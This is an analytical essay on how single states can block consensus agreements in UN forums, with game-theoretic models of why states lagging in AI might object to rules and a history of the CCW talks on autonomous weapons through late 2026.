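# How states that lag in AI can block consensus agreements, and which forum designs could withstand it

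## How can one state stop an agreement that nearly all the others want?

Consensus means deciding without a vote. The chair puts forward a text, and it passes if no state formally objects. Most arms negotiations under the United Nations work this way, so one government can hold up a measure that all the others want. Since 2017, governments in Geneva have used the same procedure to discuss autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Talks on the wider dangers of advanced AI could easily adopt it too. That raises the question of whether states far behind in AI would use it to stall rules until they had caught up, and what an agreement could do about it. How much a single objection can achieve differs a good deal between forums.

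### Consensus, unanimity and a vote

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines consensus as "the absence of any formal objection", and diplomats mostly use the word that way. Two officials in the UN's disarmament office, Ebo and Prizeman (2026), point out in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that a state can join a consensus despite serious reservations about the text. Unanimity requires every state to actively support the decision. In 2018 a conference on the illegal trade in small arms approved its final document by 98 votes to none, but Ebo and Prizeman do not count this as consensus in the strict sense, because delegates had first voted on disputed paragraphs about ammunition.

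An objection has limited force in a forum that can vote. The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus, but its rules also allow votes (United Nations, *How Decisions are Made at the UN*). UN lawyers have repeatedly held that a body must vote if even one member demands it, whatever the majority prefers, in opinions collected by the UN's trade-law commission (UNCITRAL, 2007). An objector in the Assembly can therefore prevent consensus but still be outvoted. In its 2025–26 session, the Assembly passed a climate resolution by 141 votes to 8, with the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the eight (United Nations, *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*). The Assembly's committee on arms voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted in the same session.

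Other forums, such as the Conference on Disarmament and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), cannot vote when consensus fails. The Conference is a 65-member body in Geneva that negotiates arms treaties, and the CCW's 128 parties hold the autonomous weapons talks. In both, an objection blocks a decision until the objector gives way. The UNCITRAL secretariat repeated an old warning that a body that gives itself no alternative to consensus allows a single member to "hold the others to ransom".

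### Why arms talks run on consensus

The UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created in its first resolution, decided by majority rather than by consensus. Consensus became common in the 1970s, starting with the conference that wrote the Law of the Sea Convention. According to Dipublico's essay on international law, *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?*, the larger states favoured it there as a counterweight to developing countries, which could together outvote them. Other states feared that consensus would give small minorities a veto, so they insisted on a two-thirds vote as a last resort.

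The UN General Assembly set a consensus rule for disarmament negotiations in 1978, at its first special session on the subject. The session drew 149 states, including France and China, which had stayed out of recent disarmament conferences, according to GAO's *United Nations Special Session on Disarmament*, a US government audit report. The session's Final Document gave different bodies different decision rules. The Disarmament Commission, open to every member state, was to make recommendations and seek consensus "in so far as possible". The Assembly's First Committee kept the right to vote. Treaty negotiations went to a forum "of limited size taking decisions on the basis of consensus", the Committee on Disarmament, now the Conference on Disarmament.

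In the next sentence of the Final Document, the Assembly attached great importance to the participation of all the nuclear-weapon states. It did not spell out a bargain, but the reasoning is fairly clear. States that hold the weapons have to carry out any disarmament, and they were unlikely to join a body that could outvote them. Ebo and Prizeman explain in much the same way why the practice has lasted. They say that governments regard security as their most basic concern, and that many think only a consensual outcome will be credible enough for states to implement.

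### The points at which one state can object

An objecting state can start with the rules of procedure, before any text is finished. The parties to the UN climate convention have never adopted the draft rule that would let them vote, and The Financial Express' *No consensus on what consensus is* (2023) names Saudi Arabia as the state that has blocked a two-thirds rule since the convention was adopted in 1992. The talks therefore run on consensus "by default, rather than by design", in the words of Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*. A dispute over procedure can also use up a whole session. Roberts' *Building consensus in the UNFCCC* describes how a main track of the climate talks in Bonn collapsed after an eight-day impasse over rules.

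A state can also use the agenda to block an agreement. An item held "in abeyance" stays on the agenda, but nobody discusses it. At their sixteenth conference, in 2010, the parties to the UN climate convention still listed an item on reviewing certain emissions commitments that they had held in abeyance since their fourth.

The mandate comes after the agenda and sets what a negotiating body may work on and towards what kind of outcome. A state can easily refuse one by insisting on a different priority, without attacking any particular rule. The Conference on Disarmament has gone more than 25 years without substantive negotiations because its members cannot agree on a programme of work. A state can also accept a mandate and then limit the time available for it. *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW* (Acheson, 2022), an editorial from the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, reports that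 Russia did this in 2022, when it limited the following year's autonomous weapons talks to ten days although most parties wanted twenty.

Any state can object to any sentence of a draft, so delegates have a reason to remove whatever one state will not accept. Sometimes they cannot find wording that every state will accept. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, hold regular conferences to review it. The 2015 conference ended without an agreed document after the United States refused to support the draft in a dispute about a proposed zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. In 2022, Russia broke consensus on the final day over language about Ukraine. The United States and Russia are the two largest nuclear powers, so neither objector lagged in the technology under discussion.

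A state's last opportunity to block an agreement is at adoption. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the finished Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales. *The failure of consensus* (Acheson and Fihn, 2013) lists among their complaints an imbalance between exporters and importers and the omission of their own proposals. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

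Adopting a treaty only fixes its wording. Each government then decides whether to join, and the treaty binds only those that do. France relied on this in 1987, when it let the UN trade-law commission send a draft convention on bills of exchange to the General Assembly with a consensus recommendation, but stated for the record that the draft had shortcomings and that its own position remained open. The freedom to stay out also limits what a majority can gain by voting. In 2017 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons by 122 votes to 1, but no nuclear-weapon state took part in the negotiations, and the treaty binds none of them.

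A state that merely dislikes a rule can stay out of the treaty. Blocking consensus also stops the other states from adopting the text.

### How far consensus can stretch

Dissociation is a middle course between objecting to a decision and accepting it. A state lets the decision pass but declares on record that it does not consider itself bound by all or part of it. The United States did this in July 2025 with four paragraphs of a UN report on cybersecurity, because they mentioned gender or the UN's development goals. Ebo and Prizeman see a risk that the practice will lead governments to pick out the parts of an agreement that suit them.

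In 2023 a UN working group on conventional ammunition relied on dissociation to adopt a voluntary framework for managing stockpiles safely, which it had drafted over 38 meetings. On 9 June Russia and Belarus dissociated themselves, and the group then adopted its report "without a vote", according to the final report of the UN General Assembly's *Open-ended working group to elaborate a set of political commitments* (2023). Russia had first proposed that the report note the absence of consensus, but withdrew the proposal after long negotiations. UN lawyers explained in 1987 that "by consensus" implies a collective effort to reach a generally acceptable text, while "without a vote" may mean only that nobody formally objected. The two have equal legal force. The group's rules of procedure allowed voting, so Russia would probably have been outvoted if it had formally objected. The General Assembly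 endorsed the framework that December, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. In 2025 Russia told the other states that it did not intend to comply with any of it, including the reporting.

Consensus was harder to claim for the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on international cooperation that world leaders approved in September 2024. The Assembly had earlier resolved that states should agree the Pact "in advance by consensus". The UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024) records Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, arguing that they had not done so and that there was, strictly speaking, nothing to adopt. Russia, with Belarus and Nicaragua, proposed an amendment on non-interference in states' internal affairs. The Republic of the Congo, for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on it, and the motion carried by 143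 to 7, with 15 abstentions. Nobody then asked for a vote on the Pact itself, which passed without one. According to Africanews' *Russia declines to support UN's Pact for the Future* (2024), Vershinin said a day later that the summit's documents placed no obligations on Russia where consensus was lacking.

In both cases the majority could have called a vote, and the objectors knew it. The climate conference in Cancún in December 2010 had no voting rule. Bolivia openly objected to the main decision. Its ambassador, Pablo Solón, argued that there was no consensus if any country explicitly objected, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows the talks. The conference president, the Mexican foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, answered that Bolivia had been heard and that "consensus does not mean that one country has the right of veto". She declared the decision adopted, to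 applause. The United States supported her, arguing that the parties had never adopted their rules of procedure and had in practice worked by something closer to "general agreement", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Cancún Climate Change Conference* (2010).

Cancún is a weak precedent for routinely overriding objections. A year earlier in Copenhagen, the same parties, also without an agreed voting rule, met resistance from several states and only "took note" of an accord that more than 140 countries later supported. In 2013 Mexico made its argument again, proposing that the Arms Trade Treaty conference adopt the text despite the three objections. Russia called this a manipulation of consensus, and the conference president ruled that no consensus existed. Dipublico's essay notes that the president ruled only after Russia had spoken, and questions whether a chair would treat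 an objection from a great power the same way as one from a small country.

The presiding officer judges whether consensus exists, according to InforMEA, a UN guide to environmental treaties. Chairs have sometimes passed over powerful states. In 1992 the chair gavelled the climate convention through while oil-exporting states were asking for the floor, and in Doha in 2012 the Qatari hosts ignored a Russian request to speak. But the three decisions in which consensus was stretched had less legal force than a binding arms treaty would, so a state lost little by letting them through. The ammunition framework is voluntary, the Pact is a declaration, and most parties at Cancún did not regard conference decisions as legally binding.

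### The arithmetic of a large forum

If each of *n* states independently blocks a given text with probability *p*, the chance that none of them blocks it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even when *p* is very small, this chance approaches zero as *n* grows.

| States in the forum | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 65 (Conference on Disarmament) | 94% | 52% | 4% |
| 128 (CCW) | 88% | 28% | 0.1% |
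| 193 (all UN members) | 82% | 14% | under 0.01% |

If each state independently has a 1% chance of blocking a text, the text has about a 90% chance of passing among ten states but would fail more often than not in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). With about forty members, the size the UN General Assembly planned for its 1978 negotiating body, the text would have a 67% chance of passing.

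Assuming that states decide independently is unrealistic, and for a given *p* it understates the chance of passage. States object in clusters, for shared reasons, so their objections tend to fall on the same agreements. If all 128 CCW parties decided together and had a 1% chance of blocking, an agreement would have a 99% chance of passing. If they instead formed twenty independent blocs, each with a 1% chance of blocking, the chance would be 82%. Real votes do look clustered. All seven states that opposed the Congolese motion on the Pact (Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria) were among the eleven that had issued a joint protest about a UN cybersecurity report the year before.

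Two other simplifications have the opposite effect, making the formula overestimate the chance of passage. It gives every state the same *p*, whereas most states would hardly ever block and a few would do so often. If one CCW party had a 50% chance of objecting and the others none, the average would be about 0.4%, and the formula would predict passage 61% of the time when the true figure was 50%. The formula also treats agreement as a single decision, but the same few states may also have chances to block the agenda and the mandate before anyone drafts a text.

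It is even harder to estimate *p*. Drafters change texts to avoid objections, so open blocking may be rare because the texts are weak. Ebo and Prizeman also observe that states can "hide behind" the one delegation that breaks consensus, which makes the opposition look more isolated than it is. Once Russia has objected, a second state with the same view has no need to speak. A count of past objections therefore understates how many states were ready to object, and winning over the visible objector may only lead another to object instead.

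## Why would a state with little of a technology block rules on it?

A state with hardly any advanced AI might still block limits on it to keep room to catch up. It might also object for reasons that have little to do with the technology. For example, it might want to trade its objection for something unrelated, protect its standing as a great power, avoid a precedent for restricting its other weapons, or give cover to a stronger state.

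A government's stated reasons are weak evidence of its motive. A delegation in a consensus body can object without giving a reason, and if it gives one, it will usually choose one that sounds principled. What the state accepts in return for dropping the objection is better evidence.

### Little capability, but a lot at stake

A state that lags in AI can still have a large capability stake, meaning the current and expected capabilities it would give up under the rules. Russia is well behind the United States and China in frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. Yet it is using semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, according to *No New Rules Needed* (2026), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. Strict rules on autonomous weapons could affect equipment that Russia's army already relies on.

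Civilian uses of a technology give states more reason to block rules on it. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, looking at how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely each technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. Long-range missiles are easy to recognise and have few other uses, and states have managed to limit them. States have reached almost no agreements on widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it. A state with no military AI could still worry about inspectors looking into its banks or telephone networks.

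Weak states may have particular reasons to dislike inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring has to show enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that a rival could exploit it. Often no level of monitoring does both. Between the world wars, Britain resisted arms inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors because its government believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow it. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, and although it intended to restart them later, it had very little to hide at the time except its vulnerability.

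In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal proposed the "law of the least ambitious programme", under which states will adopt only measures "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Hovi and Sprinz stress in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006) that the law applies only if all the significant parties have to agree and they consider the rule only on its own merits. Underdal later added that only states indispensable to the agreement have a real veto. The law doesn't imply that the least enthusiastic party will lag in the technology. A state that cares about a bargain on another issue, its standing or a precedent is not judging the rule on its merits, so it may block a text that would do it almost no harm.

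### Keeping room to catch up

Suppose that a state well behind in AI, measured by the performance of its best models, is considering a cap on everyone's most powerful systems. The reduced danger is worth 2 to it. Without the cap, it has a 10% chance of catching up, which would be worth 30, so that chance is worth 3 on average. The cap would remove that chance, so the state does better by 1 if it blocks the cap. If the other states offer it something worth more than 1, such as aid or access to foreign models, it does better by accepting.

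The result is very sensitive to how good the state thinks its chances are:

| Chance of catching up | Average value of that chance | Choice without a payment | Payment that changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | Accept | None needed |
| 5% | 1.5 | Accept | None needed |
| 10% | 3 | Block | Above 1 |
| 25% | 7.5 | Block | Above 5.5 |
| 50% | 15 | Block | Above 13 |

The state is indifferent at a chance of about 6.7% (2 divided by 30). Only the government knows its own estimate of that chance, and it has a reason to exaggerate if it expects a payment. It may also sincerely overrate its chances.

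The value the state puts on safety matters just as much. If its share of the reduced danger were worth 4, it would accept the cap at a 10% chance without payment. This makes catastrophic AI risk different from ordinary arms control, at least for governments that believe in the risk. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that states willing to negotiate limits on AI would probably share a strong conviction that it is dangerous. That may be true of states that negotiate willingly, but a forum open to every state also includes sceptical governments.

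The table also suggests that the states just behind the leader have the strongest reason to hold out for a chance to catch up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and argues that the incentives to sign may depend heavily on that gap. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leader and a follower, defines catch-up time as how many months the leader could halt and still be ahead. When catch-up time is only months, the follower can reasonably hope to catch up. A country that has never trained a large model is probably nearer the top of the table, where the cap is a good deal.

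Consensus gives a lagging state that hopes to catch up a reason to object early. Hovi and Sprinz point out that once a rule exists, the states that like it can veto its repeal. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have prevented the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, and after that, any permanent member could keep them in place. A laggard that allows a cap today may be able to compete in ten years, but a single member that likes the cap could then keep it in place. The laggard could still leave the treaty, but that would hurt it politically.

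If a state is blocking for this reason, it should have a well-funded programme to protect. It should ask for exemptions, later deadlines or help with the technology, and be willing to accept the rule if it gets them. It should also lose interest in blocking once it has caught up or given up. Vaynman and Volpe remark that China seems unwilling to contemplate arms control until it has caught up with the United States. The same explanation is often given for Pakistan's refusal to discuss a halt to producing material for nuclear bombs while India has more of it.

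Offering such a state benefits in return for its agreement is a familiar idea. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that agrees not to arm must get better terms than it would otherwise have had, or it will cheat. For AI, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI resources and technology could persuade states that are not at the forefront to sign. It also discusses a proposal to certify countries that follow international standards and restrict their trade in AI products with countries that do not, which would penalize states that stay out. But sharing the technology also improves a state's chance of catching up, so the recipient may demand more in return for the next agreement.

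### Trading the objection for something else

A state that has little against a rule can still object to it because other governments want the rule badly and will offer concessions in return for its consent.

Suppose a treaty is worth 100 to the other states combined and costs one objector 1. Under consensus, the objector can block it. The others would rather pay the objector anything below 100 than lose the treaty, and the objector gains from any payment above 1. If they split the net gain of 99 evenly, the objector receives 50.5, about fifty times what the treaty costs it.

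Under a two-thirds vote the objector cannot stop the text if enough of the others support it. It can still refuse to join, so its price depends on how much of the treaty's value needs its membership:

| Decision rule | Value that depends on the objector | Possible payment | Payment if they split the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 100 | 1 to 100 | 50.5 |
| Two-thirds vote | 80 | 1 to 80 | 40.5 |
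| Two-thirds vote | 10 | 1 to 10 | 5.5 |
| Two-thirds vote | 0 | None | 0 |

If a second objector also faces a cost of 1, a consensus rule can prevent the treaty altogether. If each objector holds out for 50.5, together they demand 101. The others refuse, and everyone loses a treaty that would have left 98 to share after covering both objectors' costs.

Voting also weakens objectors by making them compete. If all 128 parties to the CCW could vote, 43 of them could defeat a two-thirds motion. The majority would need to win over only one of the 43, so each would have a reason to accept a small concession before another did. Under consensus, the majority would have to satisfy all of them.

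*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) defines a "veto player" as anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Adding veto players never makes change easier and often makes it harder. Every government in the European Community's Council was in practice a veto player until 1987, when the Single European Act brought in qualified majority voting. Hundreds of laws followed, and the members completed the single market within five years. Hovi and Sprinz describe a smaller case, in which a group of reluctant countries used the unanimity rule to hold up a standard for catalytic converters in small cars. The standard passed after the Council could decide by majority, though other factors helped. The Community comparison favors majority voting, because a member it outvotes still has to obey the law, whereas a state outvoted on a treaty can stay out of it.

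My objector's 50.5 also assumes that the others can offer rewards but cannot threaten. Steinberg, in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), found that powerful states used outside leverage to influence consensus bargaining in the world trade system, "invisibly weighting" the process. The lopsided outcomes may have left some countries worse off. He called the arrangement "organized hypocrisy" because every state had an equal say on paper while the United States and the European Community dominated the agenda. A poor country that depends on American trade or protection may therefore collect far less than my figures suggest, and may not dare to object at all. Such threats work less well on governments already under heavy sanctions, such as Russia or North Korea, which may be one reason a few states keep objecting when others fall silent.

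A trade of this sort usually shows in its timing, because the objector drops its opposition soon after getting something elsewhere, such as a loan, a committee seat or relief from sanctions, even though the text has hardly changed. Governments seldom publicize such bargains, so the absence of a known deal is weak evidence that none was made.

### Standing as a great power

Some governments value the power to object for its own sake. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in 2020 that his country's foreign policy had restored its status as a great power, and that even its critics admitted the world's problems were hard to solve without Russia. A consensus forum lets Russia block decisions, much as its veto does in the Security Council, so it has an interest in keeping important decisions in such forums, whatever the subject.

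Russia trails the United States and China in AI research and investment, but it has opposed new rules on autonomous weapons and argued that each state should decide for itself how to keep its weapons under human control. The capability gap alone does not explain this position, since a government that thought only about the gap might welcome limits on all three countries because the other two have more to lose. Concern for its international standing could help explain Russia's opposition.

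A state that blocks for this reason is likely to care a great deal about who wrote the text and whether they consulted it. It is also likely to resist moving the talks to a forum where others could outvote it, even if the rule would do it little harm. A prominent role in the negotiations, or direct talks with the strongest power, would probably soften its position more than money would. Russia's record is hard to interpret because a government that only wants to protect its weapons programmes could also demand equal treatment, and a state can have both motives. Cases where a state blocks a rule that barely affects its own forces would be better evidence.

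### Fear of a precedent

A ban on one weapon can make the next ban easier to argue for. A state with few autonomous weapons but many mines, artillery shells or cluster bombs may therefore object to a rule on autonomous weapons mainly because the same reasoning could be used against the weapons it does have.

PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), a chapter from a Russian research institute sympathetic to Moscow's position, warns against an "artificial division" of weapons into good and bad ones. It argues that principles of humanity alone do not justify a ban and that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. It also opposes moving the talks out of the CCW, warning that this could repeat the "controversial experience" of the cluster munitions ban, which like-minded states negotiated outside the UN. According to the chapter,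 China and India joined Russia in opposing a binding instrument.

A state that fears setting a precedent will probably keep objecting even when the draft exempts all its existing equipment. It might give way if the text makes clear that the rules have no bearing on other weapons or later negotiations. In 1996, supporters of the nuclear test-ban treaty took it from the deadlocked Conference on Disarmament to the General Assembly. Ebo and Prizeman recount that Russia went along with this but insisted in writing that it must not set a precedent. Russia was not behind in nuclear weapons. States that lead in a technology can fear precedents as much as those that lag, so this motive gives no particular reason to expect laggards to block rules.

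### Cover for stronger states

A lagging state may also object on behalf of a stronger one that prefers to keep quiet, perhaps in return for protection or arms. Or it may share the stronger state's view and be less worried about criticism for objecting.

Suppose the strictness of a rule is measured from 0 to 10. A laggard will accept nothing above 2, a stronger state nothing above 3, and everyone else wants 8. Under consensus, the text stops at 2, so the stronger state never has to object. Tsebelis would call the stronger state's veto "absorbed", since it changes nothing as long as the laggard has one too. If the others pay the laggard to accept any rule, the limit rises only from 2 to 3.

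If instead the stronger state's limit were 2 and the laggard's 3, removing the laggard's objection would not by itself change the outcome. But the stronger state would then have to object itself, and might find that embarrassing enough to compromise. In the 1980s Britain was the most reluctant member in the European Community's negotiations on pollution from large power plants. Hovi and Sprinz relate that the other governments compensated Britain's allies until it stood alone, and that it then made concessions and agreed to the directive. So compensating an objector's allies can be worthwhile if the objector dislikes being isolated.

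The most direct evidence that a laggard is providing cover for a stronger state is that the stronger state stays silent while the laggard objects, then speaks up as soon as the laggard yields. Votes in forums where one state cannot block a decision can also help, because they show which other governments share the objection. It would also be suspicious if a laggard defended a weapon that it neither makes nor plans to buy but that its main ally produces.

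### Why laggards might want the rules more than leaders do

There is a good case that a state lagging in AI would support rules on it. A cap on the most powerful AI systems binds the countries that have them or soon will. A state far below the cap gives up nothing today and gains some protection from rivals that would otherwise pull further ahead.

My first example left that protection out. Suppose that, without a cap, the laggard fails to catch up nine times in ten, and each failure leaves it 2 worse off because the leader has grown stronger. The cap then spares it an average loss of 1.8. Adding its share of the reduced danger makes the cap worth 3.8 to the laggard, compared with 3 for the chance of catching up, so it signs without any payment. A loss of just over 1.1 per failure would be enough for it to sign. Much of the disagreement about laggards is over whether they fear falling behind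 more than they hope to catch up.

The leader, meanwhile, may be the one that needs persuading. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two rivals deciding whether to enter an AI treaty when one is well ahead. The leader wants an equal agreement less if it is more likely to win a race, values winning more, or fears disaster less. Suppose the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning is worth 2, and losing is worth nothing. There is also a 30% chance that the race ends in a catastrophe, which is worth nothing to either side. A leader with an 80% chance of winning a race that ends safely can expect 0.8 × 0.7 × 2 = 1.12 from racing, so it refuses the agreement. The laggard can expect only 0.28, so both would gain if it offered the leader concessions worth between 0.12 and 0.72. If the chance of catastrophe were 40%, the leader's expected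 value from racing would fall to 0.96 and it would sign without any concession.

*Agreements Have a Clock* argues that leader and follower both fear what an unrestrained rival would do, and that this shared fear makes an agreement worth having. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could push countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

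Verifying that a lagging state complies with an agreement should also be easier. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state is more tempted to cheat when a secret programme is more likely to succeed quickly. A state with little expertise has a small chance of quick success, so others need to monitor it less closely.

Whether all this outweighs the hope of catching up depends a good deal on the type of rule. A common ceiling lets laggards keep improving until they reach it, while a rule that fixes today's ranking keeps them behind. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a separate limit on battleships for each naval power, and Japan's was smaller than those of Britain and the United States. Japan signed, but left the naval treaty system in the 1930s. Supporters of AI limits who want laggards on their side therefore have reason to prefer a common ceiling, although leading states may find that harder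 to accept.

States' positions on autonomous weapons give the opposite prediction some support. PIR Center, which is unsympathetic to a ban, lists most Latin American states and many African ones among those that want new prohibitions. Few of them have much prospect of building such weapons soon. That fits the top rows of the first table, where a state has little hope of catching up and loses almost nothing by accepting the rule. If laggards block because they hope to catch up, most blockers should be countries with serious programmes that are still some way behind, and few should be countries with no programme.

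## How were the autonomous weapons talks blocked?

In thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have never had a finished treaty to accept or reject. Opponents of binding rules have held up the talks at earlier stages, through disputes over the agenda, the number of meeting days and above all the mandate. The convention is a short framework with five protocols, each on one kind of weapon or hazard, such as landmines or blinding lasers. Supporters of binding rules want a sixth protocol on autonomous weapons. An annual meeting or a review conference, held about every five years, can open negotiations on it, but only if none of the 128 parties objects.

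### From the first talks to the failed mandate of 2021

In November 2013 the parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons informally, and experts met in Geneva for about a week in each of the next three years, with no power to decide anything. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts, a formal body open to every party. The Group was due to start in August 2017, but too many states had not paid their dues, so it first met that November. Some of the delay in the CCW has come from ordinary problems like this.

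Russia was sceptical of the talks from the start, arguing in a working paper for the 2017 meeting that their main problem was the lack of working examples of such weapons. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the Group negotiate a binding instrument to keep humans in control of a weapon's critical functions (selecting and attacking targets). Russia, the United States, Israel, South Korea and Australia opposed this. That November, most parties wanted ten days of talks in 2019, but Russia held out for fewer and they settled on seven. Russia again held out for fewer days when the parties set the 2023 calendar.

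The Group did agree on 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019. One confirms that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to these weapons. An interviewee explaining Switzerland's position to Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service, cited the principles as an example of significant progress.

The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, was the first real opportunity to move from discussion to negotiation. Many states wanted a mandate for treaty talks, but others refused, including the United States, Russia and India. The United States had suggested a non-binding code of conduct instead. The conference told the Group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and the parties promised to "intensify" their efforts in 2022. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of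 war, welcomed the promise but called the decisions "missed opportunities".

### Talks without an agenda

In March 2022, two weeks after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let the Group adopt its agenda, complaining that closed airspace and other restrictions had kept its experts from reaching Geneva. The chair moved the discussion into informal mode, in which delegates can talk but cannot adopt anything. This suits an objector fairly well, because the meeting loses time for decisions while the other delegations can keep talking, which makes the objection look less drastic than a walkout.

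ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2022) noted after the Group's July 2022 session that more and more states supported binding rules. This did not produce a treaty mandate, but in November 2023 the parties gave the Group a new task: to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The decision left open what kind of instrument that would be.

A year later, the annual meeting of the parties on 13–15 November 2024 also had to go into informal mode. It adopted a final report, but on autonomous weapons the meeting only recalled the 2023 decision (United Nations, 2025). The 2025 annual meeting was even shorter. Its president, Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda, had accepted the job on the understanding that the format would be brief. Delegates skipped the general debate, set the dates for 2026 and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.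 The annual meeting is the only yearly meeting with the power to change the Group's mandate, and it left the mandate unchanged in both years.

### The rolling text and its last week

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group, worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of comments. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a first version from 26 November 2024 and five full or partial revisions by September 2025. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The draft's main safeguard was "context appropriate human judgment and control", as quoted in ThePrint's report on the March 2026 session.

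The December version opened with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Negotiators often use this rule because it lets a government accept a paragraph provisionally and still trade it later. It also means that nothing drafted over three years is settled until the end of the talks. At an informal consultation in January 2026, some participants pointed out that the draft had already lost agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. By then, In den Bosch was urging delegations not to bring in new ideas.

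Support for negotiating on the basis of this text grew quickly. WILPF, a women's peace organisation and the parent of Reaching Critical Will, counted over 40 states in favour at the start of the March 2026 session and over 70 by the end of that week, after a group of African states had joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reported in August that over 70 states were in favour, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Those 66 were 52% of the 128 parties, a narrow majority. Campaigners usually quote larger numbers, which measure support for less specific positions.

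The Group's final session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. A majority supported the draft, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed diplomats' accounts. One diplomat feared that delegates would run out of time and drop provisions they had discussed for years. A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States also formally approached at least six governments to win support for its view of the draft, which one diplomat took as a sign that it wanted consensus.

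Turkey also applied pressure. On the last day it agreed to join the consensus, but only on a stated understanding about the set of elements, according to a United Nations transcript. A government that does this lets the text through and puts its own reading of it on record for the next round.

In den Bosch later told the review conference's preparatory committee that the Group had adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September (United Nations transcript, 2026). News agencies dated the agreement to Saturday, when the Dutch foreign minister announced it. It is less clear how much the report was weakened before it was adopted. Before the session, the ICRC had judged the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations and asked the Group to keep every element. Afterwards, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that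 the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but still gave states enough to negotiate on. Burkhalter, writing for Swissinfo, notes that the definition and some basic principles survived. Campaigners pressing for a treaty called the report heavily watered down, but Human Rights Watch was also pressing for one, and by its account the cuts did not prevent negotiations. In November the parties would have a usable text and would need only to decide to start.

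### The fight over when observers may speak

The Seventh Review Conference was due to open on Monday 16 November 2026. The dispute began the week before at two smaller annual meetings, one on mines and booby traps and the other on explosive remnants of war, the unexploded shells and bombs left after fighting. Russia would not agree to the agenda, the rules of procedure or the organisation of work unless the parties limited when observer organisations could speak. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda.

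*Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but he quotes the recorded statements. Russia targeted the European Union, which has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and in recent years has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. A Russian representative accused the EU of misusing its observer status to "politicise the discussion". Russia wanted all observers, including campaign groups, to speak in one slot at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". It also wanted the whole slot to end if any party reported a breach.

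Ireland, then holding the EU Council presidency, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany and other members objected that one delegation could overrule the conference president. The United Kingdom said that placing observers at the end of the day implied they had nothing to add. The United States also criticised the Russian conditions, so the two main opponents of binding rules were not acting together on procedure.

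Russia's complaint has some basis, since the EU does use a weapons forum to talk about Ukraine. But all 27 EU members are parties themselves and could each have said the same thing, so the restriction would have done little to keep the subject of Ukraine out of the discussion. In practice, it made every decision that week depend on a question unrelated to autonomous weapons.

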